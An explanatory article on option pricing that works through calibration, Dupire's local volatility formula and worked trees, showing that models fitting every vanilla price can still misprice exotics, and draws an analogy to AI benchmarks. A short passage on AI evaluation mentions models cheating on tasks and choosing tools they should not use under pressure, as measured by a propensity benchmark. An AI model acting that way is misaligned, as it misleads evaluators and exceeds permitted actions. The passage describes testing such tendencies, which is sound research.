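# Does a good fit to standard tests determine behaviour on new kinds of test? Option-pricing models and AI benchmarks

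## What are vanilla and exotic options, and what does it mean to calibrate a model?

An option is a contract whose payoff depends on the future price of something else, such as a share, a stock index or a currency. Banks price complex options with mathematical models, which they first tune to reproduce the market prices of simple options. This practice raises a general question. If a model reproduces every result in a test battery (a fixed set of tests used to fit or score it), what does that imply about its results on another type of test, one that measures something else or uses another format? Option pricing is a good place to start because mathematicians can answer much of this question exactly there. People who judge artificial intelligence (AI) systems by their scores on standard benchmarks face a version of the same question.

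### Calls, puts and what they cost

A call gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a set price, the strike, on a set date, the maturity. A put gives the right to sell on the same terms. Suppose a call and a put on a share both have a strike of 100 and mature in one year. If the share ends the year at 112, the call's holder can buy it for 100, so the call pays 12 and the put pays nothing. If the share ends at 90, the put pays 10 and the call pays nothing. If S is the final price and K is the strike, the call pays max(S − K, 0) and the put pays max(K − S, 0). Standard calls and puts that the holder can exercise only at maturity are vanilla options. Their payoff depends only on the asset's price at maturity, not on its earlier prices.

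To price the call, suppose that interest is zero, a share costs 100 now, and its price in a year will be either 120 or 90. The call will then pay 20 or nothing. A bank can create the same payoff by buying two-thirds of a share for 66.67, of which it borrows 60. If the share rises, the holding is worth 80, which leaves 20 after the bank repays the loan. If the share falls, the holding is worth 60, just enough to repay the loan. The bank spends 6.67 of its own money, so the call must also cost 6.67, however likely the share is to rise. At any other price, somebody could buy the cheaper of the two, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference without risk, a trade known as arbitrage.

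The same price can also be calculated as an average. Let q be the probability of a rise that makes the expected future share price equal to today's price. Then 120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q = 1/3, and the expected payoff of the call is 20 × 1/3, or 6.67. Probabilities chosen this way are called risk-neutral probabilities, and an option's price is its expected payoff under them, discounted for interest. The requirement used to find q is called the martingale condition. With zero interest, it requires the share's expected future price, as calculated on any date, to equal its price on that date.

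Cont explains in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments* that the risk-neutral probability of an event is a price rather than a forecast. With zero interest, it is the value today of a contract that pays one unit if the event happens. In the example, the contract that pays 1 on a rise costs 0.33, even if all investors think a rise is more likely than not.

### Volatility and the smile

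Real shares can end the year at far more than two prices. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a model in which the price moves continuously and at random, with constant volatility. Volatility measures the size of the random movements, as the standard deviation of the asset's returns over a year. Ups and downs partly cancel, so the spread grows with the square root of time, and a volatility of 20% a year amounts to about 14% over six months. With zero interest, the Black-Scholes price of a call is

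C = S₀ N(d₁) − K N(d₂), where d₁ = [ln(S₀/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S₀ is today's share price, T the time to maturity in years, σ the volatility, and N(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For a share at 100, a strike of 100 and one year to maturity, a volatility of 20% gives an option price of 7.97, and 18% gives 7.17.

Anyone can look up every input to the formula except σ, so traders usually run it backwards. They put in the option's market price and solve for the volatility that produces it, called the implied volatility. A one-year call that trades at 7.97 has an implied volatility of 20%. Even people who don't believe in the model still use the formula this way. According to *Vanna-Volga methods applied to FX derivatives* (Bossens, Rayée and colleagues, 2009), currency dealers use the Black-Scholes value only as a reference, to make sure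 that both parties mean the same option.

Options on the same asset can have different implied volatilities. They would all have the same implied volatility if the asset's volatility were constant, as Black and Scholes assumed. *Pricing and Hedging with Smiles* (Dupire, 1993) gives the example of options on the Nikkei, the Japanese stock index, with implied volatilities of 20% for a maturity of six months and 18% for a year. If both figures were the index's constant volatility, it would have to have a volatility of both 20% and 18% over the first six months.

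This particular conflict is easily resolved by letting volatility change with time, a solution the economist Robert Merton had found in 1973. Variance, the square of volatility, averages over the life of the option, so the one-year variance of 0.18² must be the mean of 0.20² for the first half of the year and some other figure for the second. Volatility in the second half is then about 15.7%, and a single process accounts for both prices.

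A schedule of volatilities can't explain differences between strikes. Two options with the same maturity share the same schedule, so it gives them the same implied volatility, but their market prices imply very different ones. Bossens and colleagues list quotes for one-year options on the dollar against the yen from 28 November 2008, when a dollar cost 95.47 yen. The implied volatility from those quotes is 21.0% at a strike of 82.28 and 11.6% at a strike of 101.25. Their quotes for the dollar against the Swiss franc on 8 January 2009 vary less, from 18.6% at a low strike to 16.85% near the current rate and 17.3% at a high strike. On a graph those three points make a shallow U, which traders call the smile. They also use the name for lopsided patterns like the yen's. Hull and Suo (2001), in *A Methodology for Assessing Model Risk*, describe the U as the usual shape for currencies, while for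 shares and stock indices implied volatility falls steadily as the strike rises.

Bossens and colleagues attribute the smile to at least two causes. Asset prices don't move as Black and Scholes assumed, and investors pay extra for options with strikes far from the current price because these protect them against crashes. Modellers responded by letting volatility vary. One family of models uses local volatility, a fixed function of the current asset price and time, and Dupire showed that vanilla prices determine a single model in that family. Another family uses stochastic volatility, which has random movements of its own.

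### Options that depend on the path

An exotic option's payoff depends on prices at several dates or on the whole price path. Barrier options, a common kind, start or cease to exist if the price reaches a set level. Haugh (2016), in *Model Risk*, uses a six-month knock-out put with a strike of 100 on a share that now costs 105. The put is cancelled if the share falls below 85. If the share ends at 90 without ever falling below 85, the put pays 10, as a vanilla put would. If the share falls to 84 in the second month and then recovers to 90, the knock-out put pays nothing, while the vanilla put still pays 10. The matching knock-in put pays the same as the vanilla put, but only if the share has fallen below 85, so the knock-in and knock-out together are worth the same as the vanilla put.

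A one-touch option pays a fixed sum if the share price reaches a set level before expiry. If the level is 120 and the payment is 1, the holder receives 1 when the share touches 120 in March and ends the year at 95, but nothing when it never rises above 119.

The strike of a forward-start option is set after the contract is agreed. The parties might agree today that the strike will be the share price in six months, with maturity six months after that. If the share is at 110 after six months and 121 at maturity, a forward-start call pays 11. If it is at 125 after six months and 121 at maturity, the call pays nothing. Any vanilla option with the same maturity would pay the same amount in both cases, because the final share price is the same.

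Pricing a vanilla option requires only the marginal distribution, which gives the probabilities of the asset's price on the option's expiry date alone. Exotic prices depend on the joint distribution, which gives the probabilities of combinations of prices on several dates, such as 125 in June and 121 in December.

Black-Scholes works poorly for exotics when there is a smile, as the knock-out put shows. A trader has to enter a single volatility, and Haugh asks whether it should be the implied volatility at the strike of 100, the one at the barrier of 85, or some mixture. It isn't clear which choice is cautious, because the option's price first rises with volatility and then falls. Higher volatility makes the share more likely to end well below 100, which benefits the holder, but also more likely to fall through 85 on the way, which makes the option worthless.

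### Calibration

The alternative is to take a richer model and calibrate it, which means choosing its parameters so that it reproduces observed prices. In a toy example, a share costs 100, the interest rate is zero, and the share will be worth 80, 100 or 120 in a year. The martingale condition requires the two outer prices to have the same probability, p, but does not determine p. A call with a strike of 100 pays 20 in the top case and nothing otherwise, so its model price is 20p. If the market price is 5, then p = 1/4. The fitted model can then be used to price contracts that nobody has quoted. For example, a put with a strike of 90 pays 10 in the bottom case and nothing otherwise, so it should cost 2.50.

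Trading rooms do the same thing with more parameters and far more quotes. As Hull and Suo describe it, traders collect the implied volatilities of actively traded vanillas every day from brokers and exchanges. They interpolate between them to get a volatility surface, which gives an implied volatility for each strike and maturity. Then they fit the model to the surface and use it to price the exotic at that same moment. They fit it again the next day, or sooner. Some models, such as local volatility models, match the surface exactly by design, while others fit it approximately. In *Deep Learning for Exotic Option Valuation*, Cao, Chen and colleagues ran tests on a surface of 25 points, five strikes at each of five maturities, and chose the parameters that minimised the average gap between the model's implied volatilities and the target ones.

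Banks calibrate models to vanillas because vanillas have quoted market prices. EconoTimes' *Cboe’s November Proprietary Index-Options ADV Sets Monthly Record at 8.0 Million Contracts* (2026) reports that options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, averaged a record 6.2 million contracts a day in November 2026. With that many quotes, a bank hardly needs a theory to price another vanilla, since it can interpolate between the quotes for similar options. Hull and Suo point out that a trader who swapped Black-Scholes for another model would get almost the same vanilla prices, because both models would be fitted to the same quotes.

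Exotics mostly trade privately between a bank and its client, and market prices for them are scarce, although currency dealers do give indicative prices for one-touches. So the bank needs a model, and it wants one that agrees with the vanilla market. One reason, Hull and Suo note, is that if the model misprices vanillas, the bank's own traders will find a way to exploit the error for short-term profit on their books. Another is hedging, which Reisinger's *Calibration of Derivative Pricing Models* ranks as perhaps the most important use of a calibrated model. A bank that has sold an exotic protects itself by trading the asset and vanilla options, and it uses the model to work out how much of each to hold.

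Cont calls a pricing model used this way an "extrapolation" rule, which uses the market prices of quoted options to price options that have no quote. Haugh accepts this description but warns that extrapolation deserves less trust when the options used for fitting differ from the option being priced.

### AI benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is often the share it gets right. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind such tests, describes them as ubiquitous, both for probing what models can do and what harm they might cause. A model's capability is what it can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a similar philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates having the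 capability from displaying it on a given occasion. Conduct, which researchers usually call propensity, is what a model tends to do when several actions are open to it, such as cheating on a task or reporting honestly that it failed. One test question from Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A model might work out all three correctly and still take the $10 because it tends to prefer safe choices. More of a capability can only help on a task that needs it, whereas too much or too little caution can lead to a bad answer. Benchmarks can also test conduct, as *PropensityBench* (2025) does by checking whether models under pressure choose tools that they should not use.

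## How do vanilla prices yield a unique local volatility surface?

Vanilla prices give only the marginal distribution on each date, and many joint distributions can have the same marginals. In 1993 Dupire, who worked at the bank Paribas, showed that if we consider only local volatility models, the prices of all calls determine a unique volatility function σ(S, t), where S is the current price and t the date. This function is called the local volatility surface, and a short formula gives it. Dupire derived the formula for an interest rate of zero, which simplifies the algebra, but it can be extended to include interest rates and dividends.

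### From call prices to probabilities

Let C(K, T) be today's price of a call with strike K and maturity T. Now raise the strike by one cent. The holder receives one cent less whenever the share ends above the strike, and nothing changes otherwise, so the call loses one cent times the probability of ending above K. In symbols, ∂C/∂K = −P(S_T > K), where ∂C/∂K is the rate at which the call's price changes with the strike alone. Differentiating once more gives the rate at which that probability falls from one price to the next, which is the probability density f of the share price at maturity:

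∂²C/∂K² = f(K, T).

The call prices for one maturity determine the whole marginal distribution of the asset price on that date. Beiglböck, Pammer and Schachermayer (2021), in *From Bachelier to Dupire via Optimal Transport*, credit this observation to the economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger, who published it in 1978.

A trader can buy something close to the density through a trade called a butterfly, which consists of buying one call with a strike just below K and one with a strike just above, and selling two with strike K. With strikes of 99, 100 and 101, it pays 1 if the share ends at 100, less on either side, and nothing below 99 or above 101. If the share costs 100 today and has a constant volatility of 20%, the density at 100 in a year is 0.01985, so this butterfly costs about 0.02. Its payoff is never negative, so a negative price would be an arbitrage, and the density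 can't be negative either.

### From one date to the next

The next step links the densities on neighbouring dates. In a local volatility model with zero interest, the price moves over a short interval by σ(S, t) × S times a random shock with mean zero. Beiglböck and colleagues trace the reasoning to Louis Bachelier's 1900 thesis on speculation. In each brief interval some of the probability at every price leaves, half of it for the next price up and half for the next price down. A price gains probability if its neighbours send it more than it sends them. The amount that leaves depends on the local variance, so the density changes according to what mathematicians call the forward equation, or Fokker-Planck equation:

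∂f/∂T = ½ ∂²(σ²K²f)/∂K².

People normally use this equation to work out f from a known σ. Dupire had f from the option prices and wanted σ. He replaced f with ∂²C/∂K², which turns both sides into second derivatives in the strike, and then integrated twice. Undoing two derivatives can leave an unknown straight line in K, but calls with very high strikes are almost worthless at every maturity, so the line has to be zero. What remains is ∂C/∂T = ½ σ²K² ∂²C/∂K², or

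σ²(K, T) = 2 (∂C/∂T) / (K² ∂²C/∂K²).

Dupire's formula recovers the volatility in the example with a constant volatility of 20%. At a strike of 100 and a maturity of one year, the Black-Scholes price rises with maturity at a rate of 3.97 per year, and its second derivative with respect to strike is 0.01985. The formula therefore gives a local variance of 2 × 3.97 / (100² × 0.01985) = 0.04, which is 20% squared.

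The denominator of the fraction comes from the price of the butterfly, and the numerator comes from the price of a calendar spread. In a calendar spread, the trader buys a call that matures slightly after T and sells a call with the same strike, K, that matures at T. If the share is far above or far below K at T, the extra time hardly changes the expected payoff. If the share is near K, the extra time adds value because the later call pays off if the share rises and loses nothing if it falls. The price of the calendar spread therefore depends on how likely the share is to be near K at T and how much it moves from there. Dividing by the price of the butterfly removes the effect of that likelihood, leaving a measure of the movement.

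When interest rates are zero, the calendar spread can't have a negative price, because a call with time left to run is worth at least as much as the same call about to expire. Van den Berg (2026) points out in *Mixture-Preserving, Arbitrage-Free Interpolation for Volatility-Surface Models* that there is no calendar-spread arbitrage exactly when local variance is non-negative. If the formula returns a negative variance, the quotes contain either an arbitrage or an error.

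With a constant interest rate r and a constant dividend rate q, the formula has two more terms. Coleman, Li and Verma, in *Reconstructing the Unknown Local Volatility Function*, give it as

σ²(K, T) = 2 [∂C/∂T + qC + (r − q)K ∂C/∂K] / (K² ∂²C/∂K²).

The new terms remove the part of the price change that comes from interest and dividends rather than volatility. Changing the units does the same. *Quantum Calibration of Local-Volatility Surfaces from Sparse Option Quotes* (2026) divides each strike by the forward price F(T), the price that two parties would agree today for delivery at T, and divides each call price by the forward price and the discount factor. The rescaled strike k and call price c then satisfy ∂c/∂T = ½ σ²k² ∂²c/∂k². This is the zero-interest equation, so the simpler version loses nothing essential as long as future rates are known and dividends are proportional to the share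 price.

### A tree to check by hand

Suppose a share starts at 100 and moves by −10, 0 or +10 on each of three dates, with zero interest. On date 1 it is at 90, 100 or 110 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. On date 2 it is at 80, 100 or 120 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. On date 3 it is at 70, 90, 100, 110 or 130 with probabilities 1/16, 3/16, 1/2, 3/16 and 1/16. These probabilities determine the call prices. For example, the call with strike 90 and maturity on date 2 pays 10 if the share is at 100 and 30 if it is at 120, so it costs 10 × 3/4 + 30 × 1/8 = 11.25.

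| Strike | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20.625 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a bank has only this table. The martingale condition makes a rise and a fall equally likely at every node of the tree, so each node has one unknown, the probability v of moving at all. This is the tree's version of local variance, and the matching version of Dupire's formula is

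v(K, T) = 2[C(K, T+1) − C(K, T)] / [C(K−10, T) − 2C(K, T) + C(K+10, T)].

The butterfly around the node at 100 on date 2 pays 10 if the share is there and nothing at any other node. It costs 11.25 − 2 × 2.5 + 1.25 = 7.5, so the share is at 100 with probability 3/4. For the calendar spread, the bank buys the call with strike 100 that matures on date 3 and sells the one that matures on date 2. If the share is at 120 on date 2, both calls are worth 20, because one more step can't take the share below 100. If it is at 80, both are worthless. The spread gains only when the share is at 100 on date 2 and then rises. This has probability 3/4 × v/2 and pays 10, so the spread should cost 3.75v. Its price in the table is 3.75 − 2.5 = 1.25, so v = 1/3.

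| Node | Twice the calendar spread | Butterfly | Probability of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on date 0 | 5 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 90 on date 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 100 on date 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 110 on date 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 80 on date 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 100 on date 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1/3 |
| 120 on date 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The formula gives 0/0 for prices of 90 and 110 on date 2, but this doesn't matter because the share is never at those prices on that date. We can turn v into a volatility by taking the square root of the variance. A move of 10 with probability 1/3 has a variance of 33.3, so the local volatility at that node is 5.8% per step.

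The bank can now price exotics, such as a one-touch that pays 1 if the share reaches 110 by date 3. The share is at 110 on date 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise, it can reach 110 in time only by being at 100 on date 2 and then rising. The probability that it is at 100 on date 2 without having touched 110 is 5/8, which is 1/2 for staying at 100 throughout plus 1/8 for falling to 90 and coming back. From there it rises with probability 1/6. The one-touch therefore costs 1/4 + 5/8 × 1/6 = 17/48, or about 0.354.

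Dupire also built a trinomial tree of this kind, solving for its probabilities from the first date forwards. He remarked that it is easy to find probabilities that match the vanilla prices, because a tree has far more probabilities than there are prices to match. The solution was unique only when he imposed the martingale condition at every node.

Emanuel Derman and Iraj Kani of Goldman Sachs worked on the same problem in parallel. The magazine *Risk* published a version of Dupire's paper, *Pricing with a smile* (Dupire, 1994), in January and Derman and Kani's a month later. Their paper, *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* (1994), extracts a unique binomial tree, with two branches at each node instead of three, from the smile in index options. Such a tree has just enough free parameters to fit the smile, so the quotes must determine both the prices at the nodes and the probabilities.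 *Implied Trinomial Trees of the Volatility Smile* explains that a tree with three branches has spare parameters, so the modeller can choose the grid of prices first and solve only for the probabilities, as in the example above. According to *Breaking barriers in options pricing*, Peter Austing of the hedge fund Eisler Capital much later found a discrete form of Dupire's formula that prices every vanilla on the grid exactly, whereas the usual approximations leave a small error.

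### What uniqueness assumes

Dupire's result requires that the price path is continuous, that volatility depends only on the current price and the date, that the drift is the risk-neutral one, and that there is a call price for every strike and maturity. If any one of these conditions fails, more than one model can fit the prices.

The condition on drift is easy to overlook, and Dupire warned about it himself. A diffusion is a process that moves continuously and at random, with a drift and a volatility that depend on its current value and the date. Two different diffusions, he noted, can have the same distribution on every single date. Fan and Klebaner, in *On Dupire Formula and Diffusion with Given Marginals*, construct a whole family of them:

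dX = [(1 − s²)/(2t)] X dt + s dW, starting from X = 0.

Here dW is a random shock with variance dt, and s can be any positive number. For every s, X at time t is normal with mean 0 and variance t. With s = 1 there is no drift and X is ordinary Brownian motion. With s = 2 the shocks are twice as large, but the drift pulls X back towards zero just strongly enough to cancel the extra spread. The two processes differ only in how X at one date relates to X at another. The correlation between X at time 1 and X at time 4 is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/16 for s = 2. If X were a price, European options would have the same prices in both cases. At zero interest, however, the martingale condition rules out any drift, so s must be 1.

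The probability of 1/3 at the 100 node on date 2 is an average over all the routes into that node. Because of the condition on volatility, a local volatility model applies the same 1/3 whether the share has stayed at 100 since the start or fallen to 90 and recovered. Vanilla prices can't confirm this assumption, and stochastic volatility models drop it.

Mathematicians have since worked out how strictly "depends only on the current price and the date" has to hold. The usual version is the Markov property, under which the price on any given date contains everything relevant to the future. Beiglböck and colleagues show that this isn't quite enough, using an example from the 1950s. A process starts at 1 and moves with constant volatility. It stops for good if it hits 2 in the first half of the period, but carries on if it first hits 2 in the second half. On any date in the second half chosen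 in advance, a moving path has zero probability of being at exactly 2, so a value of 2 means that the process has stopped, and the Markov property holds. But at the moment a moving path reaches 2, it has not stopped, so the price and date alone don't determine whether the process has stopped.

A second continuous martingale has the same marginals. In the second half, its paths stop whenever they reach 2 and restart at random times, at a rate that keeps the number of stopped paths constant. So the two processes give the same vanilla prices. Uniqueness requires the strong Markov property, under which the distribution of future prices must depend only on the current price, even at moments determined by the path, such as the first time it reaches a level. This example concentrates probability at a single price, but Beiglböck and colleagues were surprised to find that a similar construction works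 for the smooth marginals of Brownian motion.

George Lowther proved the uniqueness theorem for continuous strong Markov martingales. His *Fitting Martingales To Given Marginals* (2008) extends the result to a slightly larger class that allows some jumps. For any marginals that keep the same mean and spread out without sudden changes, exactly one process in that class fits. When call prices are smooth enough, that process is the local volatility model. When the price can take only whole numbers, and can take any of them at any time, the process moves up or down by one at a time. The tree above similarly limits moves to at most 10 in place of requiring continuity.

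Lowther also proved that this is the only method that fits every possible set of marginals and in which small changes to the vanilla prices always produce small changes in the joint distribution. That is a decent reason for a bank to like local volatility, because quotes change all day, but it is not evidence that share prices move as the model assumes.

Dupire's formula assumes that the price moves continuously, and he gave a case that it can't handle. Suppose that the price will jump up or down at a known moment, such as when a court announces a ruling. Call prices then change discontinuously as the maturity passes that moment, which no diffusion can reproduce. This kind of jump can therefore be detected from vanilla prices, but jumps at unpredictable times need not cause such a discontinuity.

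### A hedge for when the model is wrong

Local volatility is attractive partly because a trader can replicate any option in the model by buying and selling only the share. This property, called completeness, gives each exotic a single price. Models with jumps or stochastic volatility are usually incomplete because they add a risk that nobody can trade directly. Dupire told Next Finance that his model is the only one that has local volatility, reproduces vanilla prices exactly, allows the volatility to be calculated explicitly from those prices and is complete.

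Replication with the share works only if the share's volatility follows the fitted surface, and Dupire thought it probably would not. So he proposed a second hedge using vanilla options. The bank shifts the implied volatility at one strike and maturity by a small amount, refits the surface and revalues the exotic. It then holds enough of the vanilla with that strike and maturity to offset the change in the exotic's value. It repeats this for every other strike and maturity.

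Suppose that, in the tree, the call with strike 100 and maturity on date 3 rises from 3.75 to 3.85 and no other vanilla price changes. The probability of moving from 100 on date 2 then rises from 1/3 to 0.36, and the one-touch at 110 rises from 0.3542 to 0.3625. That is a twelfth of the call's rise, so a bank that has sold the one-touch hedges by buying a twelfth of a call. Each of the other entries in the table needs the same calculation.

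Dupire claims that this hedge works to first order, meaning for small changes in the implied volatilities, even if the market departs from the volatilities in the fitted surface. But the hedge ratios still come from the local volatility model. If the market price of the one-touch responds to a change in the call differently from how the model predicts, a twelfth is the wrong hedge ratio.

### Finitely many quotes

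The fourth condition, a price for every strike and maturity, never holds. Tegnér and Roberts (2021), in *A Bayesian take on option pricing with Gaussian processes*, used quotes for 473 S&P 500 calls from 4 January 2010, spread over 103 strikes and 14 maturities. That is a large data set by market standards, but they write that one can recover the surface unambiguously only "in the limit of infinite data".

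In Dupire's Nikkei example, the volatility of about 15.7% for the second half of the year is only an average. Volatility could be 10% for the first three months of that period and 19.9% for the last three, or the other way round, and both schedules would match the six-month and one-year quotes. But they give different prices for a forward-start call whose strike is the index level in six months and which matures three months after that. The call costs 2.0% of the index if the low-volatility months come first and 4.0% if they come last. A nine-month vanilla quote would distinguish the two schedules, but it would still fix only the average volatility within each three-month period.

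So the bank has to fill the gaps, and it can do so in more than one way. Van den Berg's method blends the call prices at two neighbouring maturities in gradually changing proportions. The blend contains no arbitrage if the quotes contain none, but van den Berg calls it the simplest such interpolation and describes a large family of others. The method can also produce very high local volatility when the price is likely to end in one of two separate ranges, because the probability density between them is tiny and Dupire's formula divides by it.

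Option prices are also noisy. Dealers buy at one price and sell at a higher one, so the "true" price is uncertain by at least a cent or so. The earlier butterfly, with strikes of 99, 100 and 101, should cost about 0.02, but an error of 0.01 in each call price can shift its cost by as much as 0.04, enough to make the density negative. More closely spaced strikes don't help, because the butterfly gets cheaper while the errors stay the same size.

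The tree is just as sensitive to small changes in price. If the quote for the date-2 call with strike 90 is 11.35 instead of 11.25, the formula gives a 108% probability of moving from 90 on date 1, and the butterfly implies a −2% probability of being at 90 on date 2. *Recovering Volatility from Option Prices by Evolutionary Optimization* (Ben Hamida and Cont, 2005) attributes this kind of instability to both Dupire's formula and Derman and Kani's tree. Lowther's continuity theorem doesn't rule out this instability, because it applies to the joint distribution and not the surface.

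The usual remedy is to prefer smooth surfaces. One approach smooths the quotes before applying the formula. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility Calibration via Automatic Local Regression*, fit curves to nearby implied volatilities and use an algorithm to set the amount of smoothing. They report steadier hedge ratios for exotics with almost no extra computation. Another approach fits the surface directly and adds a penalty for roughness, or for distance from a surface the modeller initially thought likely. Yang and colleagues object that such penalties bring in assumptions that can bias the result. They are right, but smoothing the quotes is also an assumption. A cruder choice is to put a floor under the local variance. *Quantum Calibration of Local-Volatility Surfaces from Sparse Option Quotes* sets this floor at 0.01, so its local volatility can never fall below 10%, whatever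 the quotes.

Coleman and colleagues tested how much smoothness matters in a case where they knew the true surface. They made up a share with a price of 100 and a local volatility of 15 divided by the share price, and calculated 22 call prices from it, at eleven strikes from 90 to 110 for each of two maturities, six months and a year. They tried to recover the surface from these prices with a spline, a smooth surface determined by its values at chosen points called knots. With exact prices and 22 knots, it worked well. Prices of other vanillas were off by 0.2% on average. Gamma, which measures how quickly the hedge has to change as the share price moves, was off by 5.9%.

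Coleman and colleagues then added small random errors, on a scale of 0.02, to the standard option prices to imitate the gap between buying and selling prices. A spline with 202 knots matched the noisy prices to about one part in a million by their fitting criterion, but it didn't resemble the true surface. A smoother spline with only eight knots had a fitting error about a hundred times larger, yet it was much closer to the true surface. However, the true surface was itself very smooth, almost a plane over the range that mattered, so a preference for smoothness was bound to do well here.

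With real quotes, nobody knows the true surface. Coleman and colleagues fitted S&P 500 options from October 1995 using two splines with different arrangements of knots, and the vanilla prices differed by 0.14% on average and by 0.7% at most. This is reassuring about the placement of the knots, but it can't show that the market's own surface is smooth, because both splines were smooth by construction.

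Ben Hamida and Cont instead searched for different surfaces that fit the same quotes. Their algorithm starts with 50 candidate surfaces, changes them at random, keeps those that price the quoted options well and repeats. They first ran it on 70 simulated quotes with noise of 0.1% of each price. It found visibly different surfaces that all reproduced the implied volatilities to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

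They then used about 100 options on the DAX, the German share index, from 13 June 2001, with maturities from a week to a year. Surfaces that fitted about equally well had short-term volatilities ranging from 15% to 35%, and the range narrowed at later dates. Ben Hamida and Cont's explanation is that local volatility in the first days has little effect on option prices, so the prices contain little information about it. They conclude that the hope of reconstructing local volatility precisely from call prices is "at best illusory". Their algorithm started from smooth surfaces and kept them fairly smooth, so the full range of surfaces that fit must be at least as wide.

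Tegnér and Roberts instead assigned probabilities to the candidate surfaces. They began with a broad distribution over smooth surfaces, updated it with 117 of the S&P 500 calls and drew 1,000 surfaces from the result. These draws give a band of plausible volatilities at each price and date. The width of the band depends heavily on how much noise the quotes are assumed to contain. They estimated the noise from the data, but when they set it from the gap between buying and selling prices, the bands became much wider.

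## Why can models that agree on every vanilla price disagree on an exotic option?

Vanilla prices determine only the marginal distribution of the asset's price on each date, while the price of an exotic option depends on the joint distribution across dates. For example, suppose two fair coins are either tossed independently or glued together side by side so that they land the same way. A bet that pays 1 if the first coin lands heads is worth 0.5 in both cases, and so is the same bet on the second, so bets on single coins can't be used to tell whether the coins are glued. But a bet that pays 1 if both land heads is worth 0.25 with independent coins and 0.5 with glued ones.

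Hull and Suo apply the same reasoning to markets. A model that fits every vanilla has the right distribution for each date, so it correctly prices any payoff that depends on one date, but it may misprice a payoff that depends on two. To rule out that error, a bank would need market prices for contracts that depend on both dates. *FX Barriers with Smile Dynamics* (Baker, Beneder and Zilber, 2004) describes one that pays 1 if the asset is above a level L on the first date and above K on the second. Its prices for all values of L and K would determine the joint distribution for the two dates, just as call prices determine the distribution for a single date.

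Without such prices, a model has a lot of freedom in how it links one date to the next. Suppose the asset can have any of ten prices on one date and any of ten on the next. A model then needs 100 transition probabilities, one for each pair of prices. These have to turn the first marginal distribution into the second, add up to one from each starting price and satisfy the martingale condition, which gives at most 28 independent equations. Ayache, Henrotte and colleagues, in *Can anyone solve the smile problem?*, point out that infinitely many sets of transition probabilities fit the vanilla prices. They add that what happens next may depend on the asset's volatility on the first date as well as its price.

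A local volatility model removes all this freedom, partly by assuming that volatility depends only on the current price and the date. The three-step tree shows what can go wrong when that assumption is false.

### Another market with the same vanilla prices

Suppose the call prices used to build the tree came from a different market, in which a coin toss at the start decides whether the share will ever move. If the coin lands heads, the share stays at 100. If it lands tails, the share is equally likely to rise or fall by 10 on each date.

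After tails, the share is at 80, 100 or 120 on date 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. After heads, it is at 100 on that date. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the overall probabilities are 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. The tree has the same probabilities for date 2, and the probabilities for the other two dates also match. Every call therefore has the same price in both markets, and a bank that applied Dupire's formula to the coin-toss market would get the tree.

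The tree has a 1/3 probability of a move from 100 on date 2. In the coin-toss market, the share is at 100 on that date with probability 3/4, which is 1/2 for never having moved plus 1/4 for having moved away and come back. The share moves only if the coin landed tails, so the probability of tails, given that the share is at 100 on date 2, is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. But anyone who had watched the share would already know whether it will move, because it is certain to move again if it has moved before and otherwise never will.

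There are 13 possible paths, with these probabilities in forty-eighths:

| Price on dates 1, 2 and 3 | Tree | Coin-toss market | Reaches 110? | Number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 16 | 24 | no | 0 |
| 100, 100, 110 | 4 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 100, 100, 90 | 4 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 110, 120, 130 | 3 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 110, 120, 110 | 3 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 110, 100, 110 | 1 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 110, 100, 100 | 4 | 0 | yes | 2 |
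| 110, 100, 90 | 1 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 90, 100, 110 | 1 | 3 | yes | 3 |
| 90, 100, 100 | 4 | 0 | no | 2 |
| 90, 100, 90 | 1 | 3 | no | 3 |
| 90, 80, 90 | 3 | 3 | no | 3 |
| 90, 80, 70 | 3 | 3 | no | 3 |

The one-touch at 110 is worth the total probability of the paths marked "yes", which is 17/48 in the tree and 15/48 in the coin-toss market. A bank that used the tree would overprice the one-touch by 13%, even though the tree fits every vanilla price exactly.

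A contract that pays 1 for each move pays out on the share's realised variance, because every move is 10 and the sum of the squared price changes is therefore 100 times the number of moves. The expected number of moves is 1.5 in both markets, but the distributions differ. In the coin-toss market the number is 0 or 3, with probability 1/2 each. In the tree it is 0 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and 1 or 2 with probability 1/6 each. A call on the number of moves with a strike of 1.5 pays 1.5 if there are three moves and 0.5 if there are two. It is worth 1.5 × 1/2 = 9/12 in the coin-toss market but 1.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 7/12 in the tree, so the tree's price is too low.

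The prices of forward-start options can differ too. A forward-start call that matures on date 3 and whose strike is the price on date 1 costs 3.33 in the tree and 2.50 in the coin-toss market. If the strike is instead the price on date 2, the call costs 2.50 in both. The two markets have the same transition probabilities from each date to the next, because the martingale condition and the limit of 10 on each move determine them. The markets differ only in how the share's future moves depend on its earlier path, so only a payoff that spans more than one step can have different prices in the two.

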